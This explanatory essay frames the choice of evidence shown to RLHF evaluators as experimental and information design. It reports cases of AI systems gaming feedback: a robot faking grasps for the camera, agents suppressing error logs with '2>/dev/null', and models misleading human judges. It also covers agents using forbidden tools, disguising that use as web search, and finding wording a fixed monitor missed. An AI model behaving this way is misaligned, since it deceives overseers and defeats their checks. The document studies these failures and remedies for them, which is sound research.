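# Choosing which evidence to show human evaluators as an experimental design problem

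## The evaluator, the overseer and the evidence between them

Developers of AI systems depend on evaluators, people who judge a system's behaviour from the evidence they have. An overseer is the person or organisation that chooses that evidence and learns from the judgements. Evaluators seldom see everything, so the overseer has to decide whether to show them, for example, a video clip, a summary, some test results or only the final answer. This choice affects both how accurate the judgements are and how much the overseer can learn from them about the evaluator's values.

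In an early case from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp objects by having evaluators watch video of its attempts and say which looked better. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The two look much the same in a flat image, so evaluators rewarded the false grasps and training produced more of them. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. The account gives no figure for how well the lines worked, and OpenAI claimed a fix only for "this particular problem". That limit seems right, because the researchers could design the fix only after someone had noticed the false grasps.

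### From comparisons to training

The robot hand was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on a model of human judgements. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), RLHF is still the dominant way to tune AI models to the preferences of human annotators, though closely related methods are gaining ground.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled up a procedure for learning from human comparisons to modern neural networks. The system acts, at first at random. A person sees two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the researchers discard the comparison. They fit a reward model, a learned predictor of how an evaluator would rate behaviour, to the answers collected so far. A standard reinforcement learning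 algorithm then trains the system to score well with the reward model, and the new behaviour supplies clips for the next round. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Across the experiments, people judged under 1% of what the systems did. The reward model scored the rest, so mistaken judgements could affect the scores of behaviour that nobody had watched.

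Fitting a reward model takes an assumption about how people's values produce their choices. Call the full sequence of states and actions in one piece of AI behaviour a trajectory, and its total value by the evaluator's own values its return, G. The standard assumption makes the probability of preferring A to B the logistic function of the difference in returns:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(G(A) − G(B))))

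If A and B have equal returns, the evaluator picks A with probability 50%. If A is worth 2 units more than B, then e^(−2) is about 0.135, and the evaluator picks A with probability 1/1.135, or 88%. An overseer who sees A win 88 times in 100 can use the same formula to infer that the gap is about 2. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. This lowers the 88% to 84% and caps the probability of picking either option at 95%, however large the gap.

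Real people don't choose quite like this. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) say that the assumption is false in practice, but they keep it because it is optimistic, since they expect real evaluators to cause at least as much trouble. They do replace the actual return with the return the evaluator expects given what the evaluator saw, because evaluators can only respond to what they think happened.

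In the robot hand example, the evaluator's beliefs about what happened change their choices even when their values and the robot's behaviour stay the same. Suppose a real grasp is worth 2 units to the evaluator and a miss is worth 0, and the evaluator compares a clip of the hand hovering in front of the ball with a clip of the hand off to one side. Both are misses, and an evaluator who could see this would pick the hovering hand half the time. An evaluator who is sure that the hovering hand has grasped the ball picks it 88% of the time. One who gives the grasp an even chance expects a return of 1 and picks it 73% of the time. A reward model fitted to the 88% on the assumption that evaluators see everything will score hovering 2 units above the other miss, which is the full value of a real grasp.

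### What the overseer can vary

A display is the evidence an evaluator sees for one judgement. The selection rule turns what happened (the trajectory) into a display. It is a function from trajectories to displays or, if the rule is random, a probability distribution over displays for each trajectory. The distinction between rule and display matters because a display can be accurate in every detail and still fit several trajectories. For example, a log without error messages may come from a clean run or from one in which the AI hid the errors.

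Often nobody deliberately designs the rule. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT users rate its answers without seeing the web pages it read, and OpenAI's policies allow the company to train on those ratings. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the same situation for language-model agents in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. People judge these agents mainly on final outcomes, without checking the reasoning and tool use behind them.

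An overseer who wants to design the evidence can choose which cases evaluators judge, which parts of the record they see, how condensed it is, which tests to run and report, which hypothetical cases to include, and what order to present everything in. Christiano and colleagues had to make several of these choices, and they are unusually frank in their paper about how those choices worked out.

To choose cases, the researchers trained three reward models and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random, and the researchers themselves called the method crude. They settled on clips of one to two seconds as a compromise. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, while with very short ones people spent their time working out what they were looking at. Even so, the system trained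 on human feedback never got past the first level of the game Qbert, perhaps because short clips of it are confusing.

The timing of the comparisons also mattered. In the robot tasks, a quarter of them came from random behaviour at the start, and the rest were spread over training. When the researchers instead collected every comparison at the start, using simulated evaluators, one system playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up the same rally endlessly. The early clips contained no behaviour from which it could have learned to do better.

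Leaving something out of the record can remove a value from the feedback altogether. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. A viewer can't see torque in a video, so the researchers dropped the penalty from their definition of success. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but an owner worried about burnt-out motors could not have expressed that concern by judging the clips.

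The overseer's instructions also included rules for what evaluators should assume when evidence was missing. Evaluators were to judge only events they saw in the clip. In one task a pendulum sometimes left the screen, and they were to rank a visible pendulum that had not fallen above one they could not see. If a game character was already dead when the clip began, they were to treat its play as average.

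Evaluators can have the whole record and still not know what happened, so showing them more is not always enough. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions judges who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run. For them, a single test result may be more useful than the complete source code. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make the same point with the example of an attempted mathematical proof, which a reader can see in full but may lack the competence to check.

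### Two inferences

The evaluator uses the display to infer what the AI did, and the overseer, who is a different person, uses the evaluator's judgement to infer what the evaluator values.

When people say that one thing is better than another, their answer combines facts and values, as *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) observes, so the two are easy to confuse. An evaluator who prefers the clip of the hovering hand may care a great deal about grasping but be fairly unsure that the hand grasped anything, or care much less but be certain that it did. The overseer can't tell which from the choice alone.

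Lang and Forré return to the robot hand. Suppose the overseer knows that the evaluator believed the hand had closed on the ball. Then the positive feedback is good evidence that the evaluator values grasping. The overseer can credit it to the grasp the evaluator believed in, instead of the hovering that took place, and train the robot to grasp. This takes a belief model, an account of what the evaluator thinks happened given each display. Such a model is hard to get because, as Lang and Forré concede, nobody has an explicit list of the features in which people think about behaviour. They spend much of their paper on how to manage with a less exact model.

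A display can therefore help the evaluator judge what the AI did without helping the overseer learn what the evaluator values, or the reverse, and the numerical example contains a case of each. With the white lines, the evaluator correctly sees two misses and picks each clip half the time. Hovering then earns no reward, but the overseer learns nothing about how much a real grasp is worth, since neither clip contains one. Without the lines, the evaluator is wrong about what the robot did, yet an overseer with an accurate belief model can infer from the 88% that a grasp is worth 2 units more than a miss. Hypothetical cases go further, since they may reveal a good deal about the evaluator's values while containing no information about what the AI has done.

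The overseer's inference can also go wrong when the evaluator has understood everything. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving game in which each move loses 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. The car may score more points in one clip but drive better towards the goal in another. An evaluator who understands both clips could choose either, depending on whether they judge by the points scored so far or by the quality of the decisions. An overseer who assumes the wrong basis will infer the wrong values.

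In their human studies, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to align people's choices with a chosen basis without changing the underlying values. Showing people the relevant quantities worked well, as did training them. Changing only the wording of the question also had significant effects, though not for every basis. Showing the quantities is of limited use to an overseer, because one who can calculate them already knows the values and has no need to ask. The effect of training disappeared for one of the models when people had to apply it in a new domain, possibly because the task tired them. Still, the studies show that an overseer can make judgements easier to interpret by redesigning the screen or the question, and that the same values can produce different answers on a different screen.

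A more radical worry is that evaluators may have no settled value to infer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a preference on the spot from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, they found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that shift may not be noise, because removing annotators also changes whose opinions count. But it is large enough to give an overseer reason to check whether evaluators give the same answer when asked again.

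Evaluators may also be applying someone else's values. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors what good behaviour was. For one robot, moving to the right came first and height broke ties. The contractors applied the researchers' goal to clips that the researchers had no time to judge, which is one of the roles Coyne distinguishes for annotators. The contractors' answers are therefore weak evidence of their own values.

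### Two literatures

Experimental design is the part of statistics that studies how to choose the most informative measurements. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reviews the Bayesian version. The experimenter writes down a prior belief about the unknown quantity and a model of how outcomes depend on it, then picks the design with the highest expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the design would reduce uncertainty.

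Information design is the part of economics that studies how someone can influence other people's decisions solely by controlling what information they get. In *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019), the designer commits to a rule for sending messages before the state of the world is settled. She never needs to learn the state, much as a doctor can choose a diagnostic test without knowing what the patient has.

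An overseer's rule for selecting evidence can be studied as both experimental design and information design. In experimental design, the evidence shown serves as a question, and the evaluator's judgement is a measurement of their values. Information design treats the same evidence as a message that can sway the evaluator's decision, which is why economists often classify the subject under persuasion. The two literatures developed separately, and combining them to study an evaluator's evidence is a synthesis, not an established field with its own theorems.

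Some existing work comes close to this problem. *Identification Design* (2025) connects persuasion with the statistical question of how far data can pin down an unknown, and *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) applies information design to the choice of which features a human decision-maker sees. Another AISI agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, invites economists to apply information design to AI alignment, but it mostly treats the AI as the sender, deciding what to reveal to the people who supervise it. An overseer who chooses the evidence and also wants to learn the evaluator's values has to rely on results proved for other settings. This is a particular problem for the statistical results. Rainforth and colleagues warn that a design is only as good as the model of how the data arise, and with human evaluators that model has to include their beliefs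 about things they weren't shown.

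## What training rewards when part of the record is hidden

Ordinary RLHF fits the reward model as if evaluators saw everything the AI did. Lang and colleagues proved that when training on this assumption settles on the wrong behaviour, the system is getting more credit than it deserves, giving up something of value to avoid getting less than it deserves, or both.

### Apparent value and true value

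In their model, as in the robot hand example, the evaluator judges a display by the return they expect given what they believe happened. This expected return is the "apparent return" of every trajectory that produces the display, whatever the trajectory's actual return.

A policy is an AI's rule for choosing actions. Its true value is the average return of the trajectories it produces, and its apparent value is their average apparent return. If the selection rule is deterministic, so that the same trajectory always gives the same display, then ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns the apparent return of every trajectory, up to an irrelevant constant. Training then searches for the policy with the highest apparent value, and true value affects the process only through what the evaluator can see or guess.

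Apparent and true value would be equal if the evaluator knew exactly which policy was being used and reasoned perfectly. Such an evaluator would still misjudge individual trajectories, but the overestimates and underestimates would cancel out over all the trajectories the policy produces. Lang and colleagues prove this and call the case unrealistic. The policy keeps changing during training, and the evaluator would have to update their expectations every time.

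The overestimation error of a trajectory is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its actual return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the shortfall in the other direction. Averaging over the trajectories a policy produces gives the policy's own two errors. Lang and colleagues then define two faults, each relative to some reference policy:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher overestimation error than the reference policy and a higher apparent value.
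- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy and a lower true value.

Neither definition mentions intentions, so a system can show deceptive inflation without planning to deceive. Overjustification can do harm even though it leaves the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues explain the harm with a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could describe the past week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser learns more about it, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

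The theorem compares a suboptimal policy that RLHF would select with a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not select. If the selection rule is deterministic, the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof starts from an identity that holds for every policy:

apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

The RLHF policy has the higher apparent value of the two, because training selected it and would not select the other, but it has the lower true value. The difference between apparent and true value is therefore larger for the RLHF policy. This difference equals overestimation error minus underestimation error, so the RLHF policy must have a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error. A higher overestimation error in a policy that looks better is called deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error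 in a policy that is worse is called overjustification.

The theorem is hard to dispute because it follows almost directly from the definitions, but it doesn't establish how often RLHF selects a bad policy or how bad that policy will be. Li and colleagues restate the underlying result as an inequality that helps a little with the second question. The gap between apparent and true value must be larger for the RLHF policy than for the optimal policy, by at least the true value lost. A large loss therefore requires a large error, so an overseer who could bound the evaluators' errors could also bound the loss.

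### An agent that hides its errors

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. The evaluator reads only the log. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, attempt CUDA with normal logging, or attempt it with "2>/dev/null" added to the command, which discards error messages. A successful installation produces the same log with or without the addition, but a hidden failure produces the same log as stopping after the drivers.

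Stopping after installing the drivers is worth 1 to the evaluator, a successful CUDA installation is worth 11, and a logged failure is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −4 − r, where r is how much the evaluator dislikes the hiding itself.

The two ways of attempting CUDA differ only when the installation fails. A logged failure looks like what it is, so its apparent return is −4. After a hidden failure the log is silent about CUDA. Let h be the probability the evaluator then gives to a hidden failure, with the remaining 1 − h going to the agent having stopped. The apparent return of the silence is

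h × (−4 − r) + (1 − h) × 1 = 1 − h(5 + r)

This is higher than −4 whenever h is below 5/(5 + r), and below that threshold training favours hiding.

If r is 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. Even an evaluator who thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of concealing a failure rates the silence at −2, above the −4 for an honest error message. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. The honest attempt then has true and apparent values of 3.5, while the hiding attempt has a true value of 3 and an apparent value of 4.5. Training therefore favors hiding, which raises apparent value by 1 but lowers true value by 0.5. An evaluator who knew that this agent always hid its failures would read every such silence as a failure, and the apparent value of hiding would fall to its true value of 3.

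Making evaluators more suspicious doesn't reliably fix the problem. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. Stopping is worth 1, but it leaves a silent log, which an evaluator with h at 90% rates at −4.4. An honest attempt at CUDA has an apparent value of −2.5, so training selects for overjustification: the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail, only because it shows that the agent isn't hiding anything. With a more trusting evaluator, training would instead select an agent that hides its failures. Training doesn't select stopping at any level of suspicion, because an agent that attempts CUDA and hides failures produces either the same silent log or a visible success.

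### An agent that pays to be seen

In the companion example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can also switch on verbose logging, which shows that the installation worked but produces a long log that the evaluator would rather not see.

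Compared with stopping after Python is installed, a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 5 − r, and a failure −1. If r is 1 and the NumPy installation succeeds half the time, a quiet attempt is worth 2 on average, a verbose attempt 1.5, and stopping 0, so the agent should try to install NumPy quietly.

Let d be the probability that an evaluator who sees no mention of NumPy assigns to a quiet success. Stopping then has an apparent value of 5d. The verbose attempt shows what happened, so its apparent value equals its true value, 1.5. When d is above 30%, stopping looks better, and training selects an agent that gets credit for work it skipped. Below 30%, training selects verbose logging. The general threshold is (p(6 − r) − 1)/5, where p is the probability that the installation works. Training never selects the quiet attempt, because its successes look the same as stopping and its failures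 show up as errors.

In both examples, missing output can mean two things. If NumPy's default log included a one-line success message, which the evaluator presumably wouldn't mind, they would give the quiet installation the credit it deserves. If the other log recorded the commands the agent ran, the evaluator could tell a hidden failure from a decision to stop. The overseer could make either change without knowing anything about the evaluator's values or beliefs.

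The names of the two faults are only loose descriptions. When d is 90%, the agent that skips NumPy meets the definition of overjustification as well as deceptive inflation, though it isn't justifying anything. It does so because the evaluator slightly underrates the quiet installation, by 0.25 on average, and never underrates the agent that does nothing.

Lang and colleagues also trained simulated agents with many combinations of r and the evaluator's beliefs. With CUDA, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. With NumPy it did too, except in four cases where the agent logged verbosely although the theory predicted it would skip the installation. These results are a check on the algebra and the training procedure, but they are not evidence about people, because the judgements came from a program that followed the assumed choice formula.

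### Allowing for what the evaluator could not see

An overseer with a belief model can use it when fitting the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of the examples, with r set to 1.

| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's reading of a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with the belief model | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Attempts, hides errors | Attempts, hides errors | Attempts, logs normally |
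| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Attempts, logs normally | Stops after drivers | Stops after drivers |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Stops after Python | Attempts quietly | Attempts quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Attempts verbosely | Attempts quietly | Attempts quietly |

Ordinary RLHF failed in all four cases, and the version with the belief model found the best policy in three. Knowing the evaluator's beliefs wasn't enough in the fourth, because a successful CUDA installation gives the same log with or without error hiding. The judgements therefore determine only an average of the two versions' values, and a reward model that overvalues the hiding version fits them perfectly. This is called ambiguity, a difference in values that no judgement on the available displays could detect. The other CUDA case has the same problem, and the researchers attribute the success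 there to luck, so the theory can explain only the two NumPy successes.

The test conditions also favored the learner. It had exact information about the evaluator's beliefs and the exact probability of each choice for all 28 pairs of trajectories, rather than a sample of answers.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem requires the evaluator to have some belief about each display, but the belief can be irrational and the overseer doesn't have to know it. The remedy also requires the overseer to know this belief. Lang and Forré consider it unrealistic that people form probabilities over entire trajectories, and say that writing such a belief down would be prohibitive. However, Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns.

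They also assume a single evaluator, whereas RLHF usually pools judgements from many. In the CUDA example with r at 1, an evaluator who thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure rates it at −2 and prefers it to an error message. An evaluator who puts the chance at 90% rates the same log at −4.4 and prefers the error message. The two have the same values and differ only in how likely they think a hidden failure is. An overseer who pooled their answers would mistake this difference for a disagreement about values, or for noise.

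The warning depends less on the logistic formula for choices than one might expect. Lang and colleagues describe an agent that can end up in one of three states, a, b or c. State c is the best, but it looks the same as b to the evaluator, and an agent that aims for c sometimes lands in a by accident. Because b and c get the same score however the evaluator answers, the agent never learns to aim for c. If that score is higher than a's, training selects b, which the agent can reach every time. If it is lower, training selects a.

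*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that answer questions, including questions whose answers the evaluator can't observe. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and a system can learn to predict them, every robustly capable system ends up giving the answer the evaluator would believe. Even if the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, training may still produce a system that does this, because an honest system would get the same feedback.

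The remedy, by contrast, depends heavily on how people choose, since the overseer has to work backwards from their answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped preferences that people had given between unfamiliar texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. People don't seem to hold these preferences very firmly, though this doesn't show that their original choices were random. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. The reward signal halved only when between a sixth and a third of the labels were corrupted, but the standard accuracy measure hardly changed, so an overseer who relied on it could miss the damage.

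### Evidence from trained language models

Some early demonstrations used artificial evaluators. Lang and Forré recount one in which the overseer program couldn't distinguish whether an agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad. The agent learned to approach the ghost. In another, a language model altered a file without the evaluator detecting it, which led the evaluator to accept a checklist as complete.

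In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked 45 human evaluators whether the outputs were correct. Evaluators had three minutes for a story question and ten for a program. They had access to the whole story or program, so the main obstacles to finding the facts were the time limit and the difficulty of the task.

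The researchers used two reward models for the stories and a simple automatic reward for the programs. In all three settings, training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed correctness. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one story reward model, from 47% to 70% with the other, and from 30% to 48% for the programs.

The programming result resembles the log examples. In a pilot, evaluators mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. After training, even wrong programs could pass every test the evaluators wrote, although training had never included those tests. One such program passed 27% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58%, but it usually failed the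 first test an evaluator tried. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which made evaluators more dependent on their tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the story task. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained saw a story cut so short that it lacked the information needed to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The original study's first author replied that judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other sources of information.

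They then repeated one of the three settings with the full text, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. They also no longer saw reward hacking, by which they mean the reward model's score rising while accuracy falls. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy fell back to about chance and the reward hacking still didn't return. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly. But the original reward hacking must have depended at least partly on something else they had changed, although they blame it entirely on the missing text.

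The critics didn't repeat the human study, and they made only small checks on the programming task, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The figures from Wen and colleagues are therefore poor estimates of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The rerun is still useful to an overseer because it compares training with the story to training without it. But the researchers cut the story for the reward model and the trained model together, so the rerun can't show which of the two cuts had the larger effect.

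The most recent results come from Li and colleagues, who trained three small language models as agents. In a search task, the agents had access to a forbidden tool that supplied correct answers, and the reward depended only on the outcome. Before training, the models used the tool in less than 1% of cases. Afterwards, all three used it in more than 99%. Most of this use wasn't concealed in the answers, and an agent rewarded only for outcomes has little reason to conceal it. The agents passed the tool's output off as ordinary web search in only 5% to 15% of cases.

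Li and colleagues write that training for task success drove deception to nearly 100% in all their tasks, but their figures show this only for the search task. In a role-playing task about admitting mistakes and hidden motives, deception rose from 88% to 93% in one model and fell in the other two, with one dropping from 69% to 31%. In a shopping task, all three models used forbidden tools less often after training.

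Their remedy adds a second AI, the monitor, which reads the full trajectory and accuses the agent of specific deceptions. A fixed verifier checks each accusation, and the agent loses reward for each one the verifier upholds. This avoids modelling the evaluator's beliefs, but the penalty has to outweigh whatever the agent gains from the evaluator's errors, which is the quantity in their inequality. In the search task, forbidden tool use was 100%, 99.7% and 37% in the three models with a fixed monitor that gave only verdicts. Agents found wording that the monitor did not catch, and training reinforced it. When the monitor kept learning alongside the agent, forbidden use fell to zero in all three models, and they answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without the tool.

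This worked only with a careful verifier. The full verifier first checks that any passage the monitor quotes appears in the record. Without that check, the verifier approved about half of the accusations it should have rejected, and the agent went back to using the forbidden tool almost every time.

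## Measuring how much a judgement will reveal

An overseer choosing between a full log and a summary would like to know which will produce more informative judgements before paying for any. Expected information gain measures how informative a judgement is expected to be, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) credits the measure to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley.

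Write V for the evaluator's values, J for the judgement, x for the display and H for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The gain is the mutual information between values and judgement, given the display:

EIG(x) = H(V) − E[H(V | J, x)] = H(J | x) − E[H(J | V, x)]

E is an average over what the overseer doesn't yet know. The middle expression is the overseer's current uncertainty about the values minus the uncertainty they expect to have after the judgement. The right-hand expression is always equal to it and easier to calculate. It is the overseer's uncertainty about which way the evaluator will choose, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the overseer already knew the values. A judgement therefore reveals nothing if the overseer could have predicted it, or if the odds are 50/50 whatever the evaluator values.

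The entropy of a choice between two options is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of them. It is at most 1 bit, so the gain is too, however much evidence the display contains.

### Three displays of the same behaviour

Suppose a coding agent has tried twice to speed up a program. Run A produced the faster program but deleted some old files nobody had asked it to touch. Run B left the files alone. The overseer considers two hypotheses about the evaluator equally likely. Under hypothesis a, the deletion doesn't matter to the evaluator, and under hypothesis b, it matters a lot.

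| What the evaluator sees | Chance of choosing A under a | Chance of choosing A under b | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two speeds | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits |
| The speeds and a note about the deletion, which the evaluator reads | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.531 bits |
| The speeds and a long log, in which evaluators notice the deletion half the time | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.147 bits |

With the note, the overall chance of choosing A is 0.5, or 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the right hypothesis would still leave the 0.469 bits of a 90/10 choice, so the gain is 0.531 bits. With the log, the chance under b is 0.5, the average of 0.1 and 0.9. The overall chance is 0.7, or 0.881 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the hypothesis would leave 0.735 bits on average, so the gain is about 0.15 bits. The overseer would need at least four judgements with the log to learn as much as from one with the note. Judgements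 based on the speeds alone would not help, however many the overseer collected.

The score for the log depends on how often people notice the deletion. An overseer who wrongly assumes that people always notice it will score the log at 0.531 bits, the same as the note, and see no reason to write the note. The overseer will also misread the answers. When someone chooses A, the overseer will put the probability of a at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, when it should be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%.

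Collecting more judgements doesn't correct this mistake. Suppose b is true and evaluators judge many such logs, choosing A half the time. The overseer multiplies the odds on a by 9 after each A and divides them by 9 after each B, so the answers tend to cancel out and the overseer's belief never settles. If evaluators notice fewer than half of the deletions, they choose A more often than B, and the overseer becomes ever more certain that deletions don't matter. When evaluators choose A half the time, an overseer using the right noticing rate would multiply the odds by only 1.8 after each A and divide them by 5 after each B, and would soon settle on b.

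An overseer can also recalculate the gain after every answer and use the result to choose the next display. Rainforth and colleagues say that this usually works better than fixing all the designs in advance. In the example, once an evaluator who has read the note chooses A, the overseer assigns a probability of 90% to a. Another judgement of the same kind would now gain only 0.211 bits on average, so a question about some other value may be a better use of the evaluator's time. The overseer can also measure the gain in information about something narrower than the evaluator's values as a whole, such as which of two policies the evaluator would prefer. This avoids collecting information that makes no difference to the decision.

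### When more evidence hurts

The long log scores lower than the note even though it contains everything in the note. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when this can't happen. A log ranks above a note in Blackwell's ordering if someone could write the note from the log alone, by leaving things out or adding noise. A decision-maker who reasons perfectly then does at least as well with the log, whatever the decision and their values, because they could write the note themselves and decide from that. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if the log is at least as good for every possible decision, the note can be produced from it. Many pairs of displays can't be ranked. For example, nobody could reconstruct a set of test results from an excerpt of the log, or the excerpt from the test results.

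The theorem assumes that reading and reasoning take no time or effort. An evaluator with a few minutes to read a long log takes in only part of it, and the ordering applies to what they take in. In the example, evaluators who read the log learn of the deletion half the time. The overseer could produce the same effect by showing the note in a randomly chosen half of cases. So if nothing else in the log matters, the order is reversed, and evaluators do at least as well with the note as with the log, whatever decision they face.

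Even with perfect evaluators, the theorem's guarantee covers only their decisions. The overseer sees only the judgement, and may learn less from it when the evaluators have a better display, as with the white lines in the robot hand example.

### Several values at once

An evaluator's values usually involve more than one unknown. Much of the work on RLHF then uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of each answer depends on the unknown quantities. Suppose that the return is a weighted sum of features of the behaviour, and the overseer wants to learn the weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics involved, gives the information from one comparison under the logistic formula as

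p(1 − p) × z zᵀ

where p is the probability of choosing the first option and z lists the differences between the two options, feature by feature. With a single feature, this is just p(1 − p)z².

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even choice, 0.09 when the evaluator picks one option 90% of the time, and about 0.01 at 99%. For the same difference in features, about 25 choices at 99% provide as much information as one even choice. Almost everyone would make the same 99% choice under any plausible weights, so it provides little evidence about which weights are right.

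The closest calls can be poor questions, because the two options may be nearly identical. A bigger difference in features raises z² but lowers p(1 − p). With one feature and a true weight of 1, their product is highest when the difference is about 2.4, where the evaluator picks the better option 92% of the time.

When there are several weights to learn, the overseer adds up the matrices for all the planned comparisons and needs a criterion for comparing the totals. D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the total, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction variance across the candidate comparisons.

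For an example with two features, suppose that each display leads the evaluator to expect a certain amount of each feature, and the evaluator compares it with a run that has neither. One pair of displays produces the expectations (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). A vaguer pair produces (0.55, 0.45) and (0.5, 0.5). Before the logistic factors p(1 − p), the determinants are

- clear pair: (0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2)² = 0.49
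- vague pair: (0.55 × 0.5 − 0.45 × 0.5)² = 0.0025

Unlimited judgements on either pair would reveal both weights, but the overseer needs 14 times as many judgements with the vague pair to get an equally small region. This is because repeating every comparison n times multiplies the determinant by n², and 0.49 is 14², or 196, times 0.0025. The logistic factors barely change this ratio if the choices are all fairly even.

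Rainforth and colleagues object that Fisher information depends on the true weights, which the experimenter is trying to find out. An overseer has to guess them, and the calculation ignores how uncertain that guess is. Expected information gain avoids this by averaging over all the weights the overseer considers possible. It often takes a great deal of computation, but less when there are only a few possible answers, as with a choice between two options.

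### Choosing which outputs to compare

Most recent research applies these measures to active preference learning, the narrower problem of choosing which pairs of outputs people should compare. The guarantees in this field assume that evaluators follow the logistic formula and that returns are weighted sums of known features.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let an agent collect many pairs of trajectories before asking anyone about them. Their algorithm then repeatedly picks the pair that raises the determinant most, which achieves at least 63% of the best possible value of the design criterion. They prove an upper limit on the agent's total shortfall from ideal behaviour. This limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. It also grows with the square root of the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)),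 which is about 100 if some choices are 99% certain.

The proof doesn't guarantee fewer questions. Earlier work had shown that, in the worst case, any method with this square-root growth needs a number of questions proportional to the number of rounds. But in a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, where a program generated the preferences, the D-optimal version reached the best performance with far fewer questions than the versions without D-optimal design.

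Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D- and G-optimality aim at the wrong target. These criteria look only at how uncertain each predicted difference in return is. If the plausible range for a difference runs from 1 to 5, the range is wide, but the overseer already knows which option the evaluator prefers. A range from −0.5 to 0.5 is narrower and leaves the preference open. Their greedy rule therefore asks about the pair for which

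margin of error − |estimated difference|

is largest. Once this is negative for a pair, the range no longer includes zero and the rule stops asking about it.

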